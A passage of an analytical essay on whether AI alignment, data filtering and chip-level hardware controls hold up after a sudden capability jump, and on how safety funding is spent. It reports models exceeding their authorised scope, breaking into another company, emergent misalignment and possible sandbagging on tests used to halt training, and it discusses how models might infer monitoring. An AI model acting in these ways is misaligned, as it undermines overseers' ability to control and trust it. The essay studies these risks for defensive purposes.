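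Some other results are hard to explain. After the later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one that had read ordinary text, while the model with good examples became slightly worse. Adding good examples only in the last 1 per cent of the first stage worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After later training, 15 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 13 per cent when the examples were added throughout. Adding them late makes the method cheaper, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that the lessons last because the model learned them early.

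The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on other subjects. A developer that used a new kind of training to make a large leap in capability could accidentally introduce a similar fault, and early alignment might not protect against it.

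Nobody knows how these effects change in much larger models. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 research by Ji and colleagues, who found that models resist later training and tend to drift back towards what they learned first. Some evidence suggests that this tendency grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. If so, a larger model might hold on to its early conduct more firmly, whether good or bad. The questions also test what a model chooses in written scenarios. A model of this size can't carry out a long deception, so we can learn little from its answers about a model that can.

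In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked on a different property, a model's refusal to produce harmful material. They built a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. They filtered harmful passages out of its training text, rewrote others to explain why they were harmful, and added conversations in which an assistant refuses bad requests. They also marked some harmful text with a warning tag, so that when the finished model writes, software can steer it away from words that would probably lead to the tag.

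Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time, down from 38.8 per cent. The model scored as well as before on standard tests, though it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Maini and colleagues also found that if a model learned the tags only in later training, further training on harmless material could undo what it had learned, which supports starting early. But the steering happens outside the model, so someone who stole the weights could leave it out.

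Both methods have small enough drawbacks that developers can adopt them without waiting for proof that they still work after a capability jump. In the experiment on documents about AI, good examples lowered the average score across seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. A commercial developer would notice that loss but might be able to reduce it with more work.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

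A model can't easily reveal what it never learned, even if its motives change. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, more than ten times as much as previous protections added after training could withstand. Removing the text didn't harm the models' unrelated abilities.

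Filtering helps in a jump because it is already in place, it works even if nobody notices the jump, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't get the missing knowledge. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone provided it. A model that can search the internet may find what the developer removed, so a jump that makes it better at searching weakens the protection.

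A much more capable model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself. No experiment has tested this. Pope expects AI to struggle to become competent in a new field without gathering data from it, much as scientific theory makes limited progress without experiments. If so, filtering would be fairly robust. But *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* points out that some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and that published papers often contain useful data that nobody has analysed properly.

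Both are probably right, but about different kinds of knowledge. Someone who understands how oil and water mix might invent mayonnaise without seeing a recipe, but they could only get the combination of a particular safe by looking it up or trying combinations. Filtering should hold up best against a more capable model when the missing knowledge is like the combination, such as the unexpected result of a difficult experiment, and worst when it follows from ordinary science that the developer left in the training data.

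A developer that wants its model to write good software can't filter out all the training data that would also help it break into computers, so filtering is a poor answer to a jump in cyber skills like Claude Mythos Preview's. Filtering might do more against a model that tries to evade its overseers. Tice and colleagues suggest removing detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because such text could help the model infer when people are watching.

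### GPT-6.1 Astra

Good behaviour can fail to carry over from one model to the next even without a sudden capability jump. In September 2026, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only that month.

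Even a developer with long experience of alignment training therefore can't count on its next model to behave acceptably. It is less clear that GPT-6.1 Astra had lost alignment that GPT-6 Astra had. The older model may have had the same fault to a degree that OpenAI tolerated, or OpenAI may have made its tests stricter after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's checks did catch the fault before customers had the model. If capabilities had jumped between two checks, the same fault could have gone unnoticed during internal use, in a model able to do much more harm.

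### Aligned models that help to align the next

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on bootstrapping, in which each aligned model helps to align a somewhat more capable successor, which then helps with the next. The plan therefore doesn't depend on one round of alignment training lasting through every later gain in capability. The older model can check the successor's answers, look for flaws in its behaviour and do some of the alignment research. Like other oversight by weaker models, bootstrapping requires small increases in capability from one model to the next.

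Alignment research by trusted models may remain more useful after a jump than their oversight. If last year's model helped find a better training method, the developer has that method before the jump and may already have used it on the model that jumps. A developer worried about jumps should therefore ask its trusted models for alignment research as early as it can, instead of saving their help for when a stronger model arrives.

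Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* outlines a similar path, in which developers control both an AI's motivations and its options well enough to use its labour safely. Limiting its options helps if its motivations turn out to be faulty. If an AI doing research can read papers and suggest experiments but can't change its successor's training by itself, a fault in its motivations is less likely to pass straight into the successor.

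How much AI can contribute to alignment depends on how well people can recognise a good result. In mathematics, software can check formal proofs with complete reliability, so an AI can propose many proofs, keep the ones that pass and learn from them. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* notes that no such perfect check exists for questions like how to deploy advanced AI so that things go well. An alignment method may pass every test on current models and fail on a more capable one.

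Producing more ideas doesn't solve this. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which 10 would still work after a jump. If the available tests pass all 10 and 5 per cent of the other 990, about 60 methods pass, and only one in six of them would work. With ten times as many AI researchers, about 600 methods would pass, but still only one in six would work. If better tests passed only 0.5 per cent of the bad methods, about two in three of those that passed would work.

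A better test would resemble the capability jump itself. Soares complained in a follow-up to his original post that alignment research was neglecting the sharp left turn. Automated researchers won't fix that neglect by themselves if their developers score them on how well their methods work on today's models.

### How researchers could test a leap

Researchers can't cause a sudden capability jump in a frontier model on demand, but they could cause one in a small model. The nearest feasible test would start with the models that Tice and colleagues have released, which share a design but differ in the text about AI they were trained on. Researchers would greatly increase each model's capability through long reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, without further alignment training, and measure its behavior before and after.

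Researchers would then repeat the experiment with the same total capability gain split into small steps, repeating the alignment training after each one. If the model still behaved well after the small steps but not after the single jump, that would be direct evidence that alignment depends on gradual growth. They would also need a run with small steps and no repeated alignment training, to tell whether the smaller steps or the extra training helped.

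The conduct tests should include options that the model couldn't use before the capability jump. For example, testers could give a model that has just learned to program well a sandboxed task that it could finish faster by switching off a log or using a password without permission. This would test the payment assistant's problem, whether a rule learned with few options extends to new ones, much better than more questions with two answers would.

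This should be affordable. Training each of the original models took about 20,000 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, or about $50,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Researchers could avoid that cost by starting from the released models, though reinforcement learning would cost extra. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may not be able to improve enough to imitate a large jump. A larger open-weight model would have more room to improve, but its original training data would be harder to control.

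Pope proposes a simpler version that anyone can start on now. Researchers could pick an alignment technique and a capability technique, apply both, and see whether the second weakens the first. His lists of eight alignment techniques and eleven capability advances give 88 pairs to try. He expects few serious conflicts but thinks it is very important to measure them.

A bad result would be more informative than a good one. If a small model's good behavior broke down after a modest jump in capability, developers would have little reason to trust it after a larger one. If it survived, Soares could reasonably reply that no small model had come close to the general ability he has in mind. Frontier developers could test closer to that level by applying an old model's alignment training, unchanged, to each new model. How much they had to repair the training each time would give them some idea of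 how large a jump it could withstand.

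## Do controls built into chips still work after a jump?

People can count, locate and disable AI chips without knowing what the models running on them can do. Controls built into the chips could therefore restrict AI even after a capability jump that nobody has noticed. But they could miss a jump that comes from better software on the same chips, and the strongest controls exist only as designs. A government would probably need several years to get such controls into most AI chips.

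Controls built into chips are called *hardware-enabled mechanisms*. They are functions in AI chips or their firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) that report, limit or license the chips' use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can stop chip sales to particular buyers. Regulators can also use the number of operations in a run as a rough measure of the model's capability. This measure is least reliable after a jump in inputs, when the same number of operations produces a much more capable model.

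### Finding out where a chip is

One way to locate a chip is to time its answers. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but no AI, however capable, can make a signal travel faster than light. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracts it can put it in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere.

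*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents location checks partly as a way for honest owners to prove they haven't passed chips on to banned buyers. After a jump, a government with reliable data on chip locations would know which buildings to inspect or shut down. But it wouldn't know who was using the chips, since companies can rent them remotely from another country.

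### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence for it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a US think tank, compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. It could work like this:

1. The chip produces a request containing its identity and a fresh random number, so that its owner can't reuse an old licence.
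2. The regulator or manufacturer signs a licence for that chip with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it receives another.

The chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator, because its owner can deliver the licence by any route. The security circuits can also be small. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

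Licensing is attractive for a sudden capability jump because the chips stop working if nobody renews their licences. A regulator could renew them only after seeing recent evidence about the models running on the chips. If it renewed them automatically, the licences would give no protection until someone noticed a danger and stopped the renewals.

Licence length also limits how fast a regulator can act. With 90-day licences, a chip licensed yesterday can run for another 89 days. At METR's estimate of the current pace, Anthropic's models would gain about 7 index points in that time. One-week licences would reduce the gain to about half a point, but then a fault in the licensing system could stop every chip within a week.

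### Limits on linking chips together

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A mechanism could let each chip communicate at high speed with only a limited number of others. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

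This limit works without anyone testing the model, and ordinary users with a few dozen chips would hardly notice it. But a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so the limit wouldn't stop someone from running many copies of a model that had already made a jump. Ansari also counts distributed training, which means spreading one run over several sites, among the main threats to compute controls. If methods improve enough to train models over slow connections between small clusters, the limit will become much less effective.

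### Flexible guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines all these functions in one design, called flexHEG. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secret keys and can destroy the chip.

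The guarantee processors produce signed records of the work they observe. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 5 units of computation to a model, their processors can combine the records and certify that the model took less than 12 units, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. The processors can also enforce rules, such as by stopping a training run that exceeds a certain size.

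Whoever controls the rules can change them with a firmware update. An earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) made this a basic requirement of the design. Being able to update the rules is especially useful for jumps, because nobody knows in advance which capability will jump, and governments could respond with a new rule instead of a new chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should stop working unless they install an update about every three months. A new rule could therefore take up to three months to reach every chip, unless the authorities had already shortened the interval.

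A rule could require that the model be tested at regular points during training and that the run halt if the score passed a threshold. This would catch some jumps within a single run without anyone having to read the results. It would fail if the model deliberately did badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem.

### What exists at the end of 2026

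Many of the components are already in use. CNAS notes that iPhones block unauthorised apps with on-chip mechanisms, and that Google uses similar ones to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. According to Ansari, an analysis by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND found that the H100 already counts its operations, and that extra logic could tie those counts to a licence. But the chip's designers built the counters to find faults, and users can access them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers this design the weakest against anyone trying to cheat.

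The most widely used tool is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers to report the condition and location of their GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. Customers could originally decline to use it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, points out that the software can show Nvidia that a chip is in a forbidden country but can't switch the chip off. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits.

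Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. For comparison, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that over a million of Nvidia's deliberately less powerful chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege one smuggling scheme used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on the charge. A replica could pass a visual check but couldn't sign a message with the real chip's secret key, so inspections and cryptographic checks work better together.

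### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would be the first law to require something like these mechanisms. It is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that the committee's version doesn't require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the commerce secretary could waive some requirements.

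In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act had not yet become law, but it probably would, because Congress had passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal background, quotes the Act's March text at length. The Commerce Department would have one year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and periodic on-site audits would count as one. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. Rehman makes two objections that seem fair: the deadlines are too long, and inspectors should arrive at random, because a company that knows when they are coming can move its chips.

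The act has a larger gap for a capability jump, because its requirement covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries. If a model in a Californian data centre suddenly became dangerous, the requirement would not restrict the chips it ran on. The act could still help indirectly, because it would create demand for the technology. It would also let the department keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory so that governments could later use it to verify a treaty.

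### What a halt would need

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of MIRI describe what governments would need to stop dangerous AI work around the world. They distinguish the abilities to restrict training, post-training (the further training that follows the main run) and inference (running a finished model). If nobody notices a jump until training is over, limits on new training runs come too late for that model, so governments have to restrict inference.

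The paper rates how ready the technology is for 35 possible measures:

| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High: no technical hurdles | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, verifiably shutting down chip factories |
| Medium: significant effort needed | 12 | Moving chips into a few registered data centres, securing model weights |
| Low: no working prototype | 8 | Location tracking by the chips themselves, usage limits enforced by the chips |

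Nvidia's software has since made location tracking more practical for cooperative customers, but it isn't the secure hardware that Barnett and colleagues have in mind. Most of the measures they consider ready apply to buildings, shipments and people. If a jump made a halt necessary next month, governments would have to send inspectors to data centres and cut the power or disconnect the chips.

They could find many of the buildings from their electricity use. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that uses more detailed data to tell them apart has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only where data centres cooperate. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

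### How long until most chips are covered?

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip carries a mechanism, and that nobody retires any old chips. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows *g*-fold each year, the share with the mechanism after *t* years is

covered share = 1 − 1/*g*ᵗ

If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, 1 unit of old computing power is part of a stock of 2.5 units after one year, and the controls cover the other 60 per cent. After two years, the stock is 6.25 units and the controls cover 84 per cent.

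| Yearly growth of the stock | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3.2-fold | 69% | 90% | 97% |

The 2.5-fold growth is an assumption, and a measured rate would be better, but it is in line with published forecasts. Barnett and colleagues cite one forecast of a tenfold increase over two years (3.2-fold a year) and others of a hundredfold increase by 2030 (about 2.5-fold a year from 2025). Retiring old chips would raise the covered share. Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would lower it, from 84 per cent after two years to 71 per cent if those manufacturers made 15 per cent of new computing power.

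Coverage begins only when the first chips with built-in controls ship. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop adequate hardware security. Two more years of sales would bring coverage to 84 per cent, three and a half to six years after the decision to start. The stock of chips without controls would keep growing during development and, at 2.5-fold a year, would be about four times today's stock after 18 months. Ansari, citing earlier work, allows four years for sufficiently widespread deployment, which makes the total five and a half to eight years.

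A firmware update could provide much of this coverage sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a minimal form of offline licensing that existing chips with certain fairly common security features might be able to support within a year. If half of the old computing power received the update at the start, coverage would be 80 per cent after one year and 92 per cent after two. However, owners who want to escape control have good reason to refuse the update, so it would reach the most cooperative owners first. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitting chips already in use with security hardware.

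Barnett and colleagues discuss a global moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily. A moratorium would conflict with the effort to spread built-in controls, because no new chips containing them would be made. It would also leave existing chips in use, including those running a model that has just made a jump.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think that automated AI research could speed up progress with little warning. They aren't certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they want the US to develop verification technology now, because their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible without preparation. This makes sense even for people who think a jump is unlikely, as long as the preparation is fairly cheap.

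### Jumps that need no new chips

Compute controls are weakest when a jump comes from better software. This appears to be a practical problem, because METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. A government that watched only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

In some cases, as when better supporting software improved GPT-4 Turbo, there is no training run to limit. In others, the run is smaller than the rules were written for. If a new method made training ten times as efficient, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to build what used to require 10²⁶, well below a limit set at the old figure. The restricted cluster of 1,000 chips would then need about nine and a half months instead of almost eight years.

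Efficiency gains also make the old chips, which lack the mechanism, more important. Suppose the world's stock of chips starts at 1 unit of computing power and grows 2.5-fold a year, and all the new chips have the mechanism. After two years the stock is 6.25 units and 84 per cent of it is covered, but the 1 uncovered unit is still there. If a new method then makes every chip ten times as productive, that unit can do as much as 10 units did before, which is more than all the world's chips could do the previous day. Even with 84 per cent coverage, there could therefore be enough uncontrolled hardware to train a very dangerous model. The owners would still have to bring enough of the old chips together, which is one reason to keep track of them.

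Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could probably govern only the most compute-intensive AI development. But a limit on cluster size remains useful after a software jump, because a developer with 100,000 chips could do far more with the new method than one with 1,000. A regulator could also still stop covered chips by refusing to renew their licences, whatever caused the jump. It would have to learn about the danger first, unless it already required evidence of safety for every renewal.

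### When the attacker has better AI

A more capable model can't send a signal faster than light, and it almost certainly can't forge a signature if the mathematics behind it is sound. But it may well find a mistake in the firmware that checks the signature. Millions of chips could share that mistake, so one discovery might defeat the controls on all of them at once. Designers could reduce this risk by keeping the security code short and using the best available models to search it for flaws before the chips ship.

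Physical attacks require someone to open the enclosure, so they are harder for an AI alone than for a company or government that owns the chips and has AI to advise it. CNAS notes that manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It suggests making chips tamper-evident first, so that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find, and working towards tamper-proof chips later.

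Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard in general, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals that nobody can break unnoticed. Seals suit nuclear material because building a weapon from it takes time. For AI, tamper-evidence depends on gradual progress. If inspectors visit every six months, someone could break the seals in January and train a dangerous model by March, before inspectors discover the break in June. Seals that report a break immediately would help, as would chips that automatically destroy their keys when tampered with.

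### Someone has to use it

Nvidia has said its GPUs contain no remote off switch, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't require one. Even if future chips had one, governments might be as reluctant to use it as companies are to keep their promises to stop.

Petrie and colleagues consider giving several states joint control, and the voting rule would matter a great deal after a jump. Suppose five states share control, the evidence is unclear, and each state independently has a 30 per cent chance of favouring a halt. The chance of a halt is about 0.2 per cent if all five must agree to stop the chips, but about 83 per cent if all five must agree to renew the licences. The second rule is much safer after a jump, but it gives every member a veto over everyone's computing, which few states would accept in ordinary times.

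States could also leave the agreement by making chips without the mechanism. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, states stay if they detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75 per cent, they see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they do not value victory much more highly than the existing balance of power. A large software jump could break the first condition, because a state that suddenly found itself far ahead might think it could win before anyone responded.

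### Objections from industry and the public

The chip industry's main public objection has been that the technology may not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment, but less than three weeks later it made its own tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The objection is now weak for basic location tracking, but much stronger for tamper-proof enclosures and enforced limits on training, which nobody has built for AI chips.

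Manufacturers also worry that foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can disable. CNAS replies that on-chip controls could open up markets by replacing broad export bans with narrower ones. That may persuade a company that can't sell to a country at all, but one that already sells there freely has more to lose from the controls.

Some people fear that chip controls would let governments learn what everyone does with their computers. CNAS answers that the mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and that they belong mainly on specialised data-centre chips. A company could also use FlexHEG records to prove that it had kept to a limit while revealing almost nothing else. This answers the concern well for the contents of a training run but less completely for ownership, because Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions would need occasional physical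 inspections, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

The fear of a central off switch is harder to answer. A government could use it against political opponents or another country's economy, and a hacker who stole the signing key might be able to blackmail everyone who depended on the chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for abuse is significant, and propose either requiring several major states to approve every rule or using the mechanism only for verification, which would give states no new power to coerce anyone. Their design also separates the system that destroys tampered chips from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

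Verification alone would remove most of the danger of abuse, but it would also remove the ability to stop chips quickly, the most useful feature after a jump. As a compromise, chips with expired licences could fall back to a simple rule that blocks large training runs but lets hospitals and small businesses keep using modest clusters. This would limit the harm from a false alarm or a stolen key, and might make officials more willing to act on uncertain evidence. It wouldn't stop a dangerous model that could run on a few chips.

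## Does the field spend too little on measures that survive a jump?

The field probably spends too little on some measures that would survive a jump. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, optimistically counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technology to verify how others use their AI chips. It is much harder to say whether the field spends too little on such measures overall, because funders and surveys don't sort their figures by what would still help after a jump.

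The argument that they get too little has three premises:

1. Jumps are likely enough to matter.
2. Some safety measures survive them much better than others.
3. Money and talent go to work that is cheap and shows results, while most of the surviving measures are expensive or have little to show.

The first premise is reasonable for moderate jumps, since about one in ten of Anthropic's recent models came out five months ahead of the trend. It is far more speculative for jumps of several years. The second premise is true, but one budget often covers both measures that would survive a jump and measures that wouldn't. For example, the same security team pays for a cap on outgoing data and an alarm system, and the cap may survive a jump that defeats the alarm.

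Even if the third premise is also true, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because a measure with very little funding can still have enough if more money wouldn't improve it much.

### Where the people work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has an unusually detailed count of staff. It estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Adding up its active technical organisations by category gives these totals for the four largest categories and two smaller ones:

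| Kind of technical work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| "AI security" | 21 |
| AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned) | 11 |

The survey has no category for weight security or chip controls. Most of the 21 people under "AI security" work at firms that test or protect models in use, which is a different job from guarding the weights.

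The survey can't show whether about five times as many people test models as secure them, because it puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 of the people it counts at Anthropic, for example, appear under interpretability. It also covers only organisations that focus on AI safety, so it leaves out the security engineers at AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers, who do most of the work of protecting model weights.

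The survey's counts for individual organisations can also be quite inaccurate. A reader from one academic centre estimated that it had 18 technical staff, while the survey counted 10. Another reader thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted at his own institute worked on the relevant risks.

The shortage of people working on verification is more convincing evidence of underspending because it doesn't depend on comparing two categories. However many people work on evaluations, fifty is very few for verification when most of the promising technologies have no working prototype and governments would need several years to get strong controls into most chips.

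Nobody appears to have published a count of research papers sorted by whether the measures they study would survive a jump. Such a count would be misleading anyway, because security teams may not publish exactly how their defences work, since doing so could help attackers.

### Where the grants go

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's combined commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

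The funder doesn't report how much of this goes to security, but it describes four recent grants:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do rigorous alignment research
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress
- an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety

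These four grants total about $308 million. If Resolution's research produces alignment that survives a jump, about half of the money went to a surviving measure. If it doesn't, the share could be close to zero. The funder chose which grants to highlight, so they aren't a fair sample of its work, but they show how much the answer depends on whether alignment survives a jump, which no experiment has settled.

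They are also some evidence against the third premise. Resolution received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, and rigorous alignment research is neither cheap nor likely to produce a simple score.

Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an unverified page, splits the funder's spending by type of work. It puts AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million, including $34 million (68 per cent) for evaluations and benchmarking. But Coefficient Giving's own total for that year is more than three times as large. If both the $34 million and the larger total were right, evaluations would have received about 20 per cent. The two totals may cover different things, so neither percentage is good evidence.

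Smaller funders seem to have a clearer preference for testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects that measure how much AI helps people with cyber operations, and whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Founders Pledge (2026), which advises donors, made five grants in the first half of the year to help regulators test models and to make the institutions that use the results more durable.

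Governments have funded alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded £27 million to 60 alignment projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Canada contributed $1 million for four projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

One funder, Jaan Tallinn, names chip controls as a priority. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and wants off-switches, certified data centres and hardware-level controls. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders who are expected to give about $1.8 billion in total in 2026, though many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice. Tallinn's fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million, about 2 per cent of the total, and chip controls are only one of its many interests.

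### What the companies pay for themselves

Philanthropists have less reason to pay for weight security than for most safety work, because the companies already have a commercial reason to prevent theft. Anthropic has reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, seven times the number of people listed under "AI security" in the field survey. Some of the 150 will do work that has little to do with jumps, since a more reliable product isn't necessarily harder to steal. Still, one company can move more people into security with a single decision than a survey of nonprofits and research groups finds working on it.

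OpenAI's monitoring is another large expense that no grant database records. It adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used by the work being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates it because OpenAI monitors only some of its work. If that work used 30 per cent of the company's compute, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the monitors would use one sixth of the new total.

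Monitoring is also a contest of skill, so heavy spending on safety doesn't necessarily mean heavy spending on measures that survive.

A developer may spend a lot on security and still spend too little, because a theft also harms other people. Suppose a theft of model weights would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and better security would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. The improvement is worth $100 million to the developer and $1.1 billion to everyone together. A developer that considers only its own losses will refuse to pay $300 million for it, even though the total benefit is much larger. This is a better reason to expect underspending on weight security than any count of grants, and it applies with or without a jump. The reason is stronger if a jump raises the harm to other people more than it raises the developer's own loss.

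### Evaluations have more to show

The results of security work are harder to see than those of an evaluation, which produces a score and usually a paper or a news story. If a security team spends $20 million in a year and no model weights are stolen, nobody can tell whether the team stopped three attacks or whether no one attacked.

Voters seem to respond to disaster spending in much the same way. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand, even though $1 of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. Politicians seeking re-election therefore have little reason to prepare.

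The study supports the third premise only by analogy. Unlike most voters, professional grantmakers can study a problem for months. Floods and storms also happen often enough for researchers to estimate what preparation saves, whereas nobody has such an estimate for AI. But OpenAI's behaviour fits the pattern, since it rebuilt its research environments after its models broke into another company.

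Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes the more radical argument that work on highly legible problems can do more harm than good. A problem is legible if company leaders and officials can easily understand it, and they are unlikely to deploy an AI until such problems are solved. But they may deploy it without noticing that an obscure problem is unsolved. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He expects funders and researchers to neglect the same problems that leaders overlook.

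A developer with excellent tests might feel safe enough to train its next model sooner, even though nobody has worked out what to do if the tests come too late to catch a capability jump.

One reader doubted that leaders stop for legible problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders go ahead anyway, solving a legible problem makes the AI safer without speeding them up. Dai also mentions Christiano's counterargument that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem to gain the knowledge they need for a harder one. Both objections weaken the claim that work on legible problems does harm, but they don't show that funders give obscure problems enough attention.

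Dai's argument doesn't fit weight security very well, because everyone understands theft, even if they can't see whether the security is working. Most of the examples in his follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, are philosophical or strategic. His argument better fits Soares's fear that alignment will fail when capabilities leap, because many leaders don't recognise that problem and no one can tell from good results on today's models whether it has been solved.

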